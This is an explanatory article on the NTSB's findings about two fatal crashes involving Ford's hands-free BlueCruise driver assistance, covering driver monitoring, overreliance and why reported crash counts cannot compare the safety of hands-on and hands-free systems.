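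It is uncertain whether that rule would have prevented this crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes a long glance that triggered a warning 29 seconds before the crash, so most of that glance must have come before the 30 seconds began. Without that part, the known glances total roughly 10 to 13 seconds, and an alert based on them might have come just before impact. The driver may also have looked away at times for which no gaze data survive.

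The driver received a second warning, a light and a sound, eight seconds before the crash, which was early enough for him to stop. The Honda was then about 270 metres ahead and already in view, and the Ford would have needed about 70 metres to stop, braking at 8 m/s². Any glance he gave the road after the warning did not lead him to brake, and he was soon looking at the screen again.

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera data showed the driver's gaze on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. Tests with a similar car confirmed that the software could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight. She may have been looking at the phone, or facing the road without taking in what was there.

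### Overreliance or mode confusion

The NTSB attributes the San Antonio crash to distraction, probably by the navigation display, that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It attributes the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by the phone, that stemmed from overreliance and misuse. Investigators estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to the car's speed-limit assistance also contributed.

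Neither probable cause mentions mode confusion, and the evidence gives little reason to suspect it. The San Antonio driver correctly told police that BlueCruise was on. Twice earlier in the trip, the system had changed from hands-free to hands-required mode, and each time he applied force to the wheel within two seconds of the visual alert, which suggests he was keeping track of the mode at those times. The Philadelphia driver said her car was in "auto drive". She evidently knew that the automation was on, but it is unclear from the phrase whether she thought she still had to supervise.

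The findings therefore support overreliance more than mode confusion, but overreliance is also an inference from behaviour. In the San Antonio case, the NTSB inferred it from the driver's glances, the earlier warnings and signs that he understood the system. However, people also read navigation screens when driving manually, and investigators had no record of how this driver behaved without automation. The Philadelphia driver had so much alcohol in her blood that she might have hit the Elantra even without automation.

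A third possibility is a faulty mental model. The NTSB rules out inexperience in San Antonio because the driver had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and could talk knowledgeably about BlueCruise. But experience could have misled him, because he would not have learned from ordinary traffic or the manual that the car might not slow down for a vehicle it had never detected moving.

Nobody established what he expected, because he declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. A correct mental model could hardly have helped in the last five seconds, when he barely looked at the road, but it might have helped earlier, when he was deciding whether it was safe to study the screen. The NTSB states that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either crash, although it could not determine how much experience the Philadelphia driver had.

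The NTSB makes six new recommendations in the report. It asks the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require better driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, recorders that store what the automation was doing, and automatic notification of the carmaker after a serious crash. It asks Ford to improve its monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, and limit speeding. It asks the Department of Transportation for design guidelines that include "promoting driver engagement by design". The NTSB also repeats an earlier call for technology that detects alcohol impairment in all new cars.

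The NTSB uses "engagement by design" partly to mean cooperative steering. It cites Fuchs and colleagues (2024), who found that sharing the steering between the driver and the system makes lane centering less precise but improves driver engagement. Pipkorn and colleagues had suggested something similar without testing it. The NTSB adds that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

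BlueCruise already had cooperative steering, but neither driver was using it, and nothing in a hands-free car requires the driver to steer. The NTSB says the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, although the only picture of him does not show his hands. The Philadelphia driver seemed to be resting her forearms on the wheel.

### An earlier crash in a hands-on car

In 2016, a Tesla hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot required the driver to hold the wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip, but the sensor detected torque from the driver on the wheel for only 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

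The Williston driver could have had a hand resting on the rim for much of the other 99% without the sensor registering it. In the trial by Mueller and colleagues, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel just before about half of the initial reminders, and the sensor had not registered it.

The San Antonio records are more informative because they include the driver's gaze, but they cover every glance only for the last five seconds. The Philadelphia record shows that gaze can also be misleading. Investigators had more direct evidence of disengagement in Mountain View, California, in 2018, because the driver had been playing a game on his phone while the automation was on.

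These cases show that drivers can disengage in a hands-on car and in a hands-free car with a camera. They can't show which happens more often, because the NTSB investigates crashes that happened and doesn't see any crashes that a camera prevented by reminding drivers to put their phones down.

### Why crash counts do not settle the matter

Larger numbers do not necessarily solve this problem. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35. These counts alone do not show that Ford's system is about 70 times safer.

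Much of the gap may come from how the companies find out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data its cars transmitted. Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect crashes and do not transmit whether an airbag has gone off. Ford heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses some crashes.

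Even complete counts would need to be divided by the distance driven with each system, and the type of road would still matter. Suppose that hands-free and hands-on systems are equally safe on any given road, with one crash per million kilometres on motorways and three on other roads. Drivers cover 100 million kilometres with each system:

| System | Motorway (million km) | Other roads (million km) | Crashes |
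|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free | 90 | 10 | 90 + 30 = 120 |
| Hands-on | 40 | 60 | 40 + 180 = 220 |

The hands-on system has nearly twice as many crashes only because people use it on more dangerous roads. Real systems also differ in where drivers can use them. Ford restricts hands-free BlueCruise to mapped motorways, while its hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings.

Drivers also differ between brands. In a survey of owners of three makes of car, cited by the NTSB, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the makes. A difference in crash rates between brands could therefore reflect the owners, the marketing or the emergency braking as easily as the rules about keeping hands on the wheel.

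An IIHS study by Cicchino (2024), which the NTSB describes, compared certain Nissan and BMW models that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. This is evidence against large safety benefits, but the study included crashes whether or not drivers had switched the system on.

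That distinction matters because partial automation may be on for only a small share of driving. In the Volvo trial, drivers used Pilot Assist for about 23% of the motorway time analysed, and such roads carry about a third of US traffic. If that pattern were typical, the system would be on for about 8% of all driving. Halving the crash rate during that time would lower the car's overall rate by only about 4%, if crashes were spread evenly over all driving. A change that small would be hard to detect, whether it was a benefit or a harm.

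To compare hands-on and hands-free driving fairly, researchers would need the number of crashes and the distance driven in each mode on the same roads, preferably in the same model of car. Ford's BlueCruise offers both modes, and one of the company's data programmes records which is active while a participating car is on a mapped motorway. Ford would have to link those records to a complete list of crashes and allow for drivers choosing the hands-free mode when the road looks easy.
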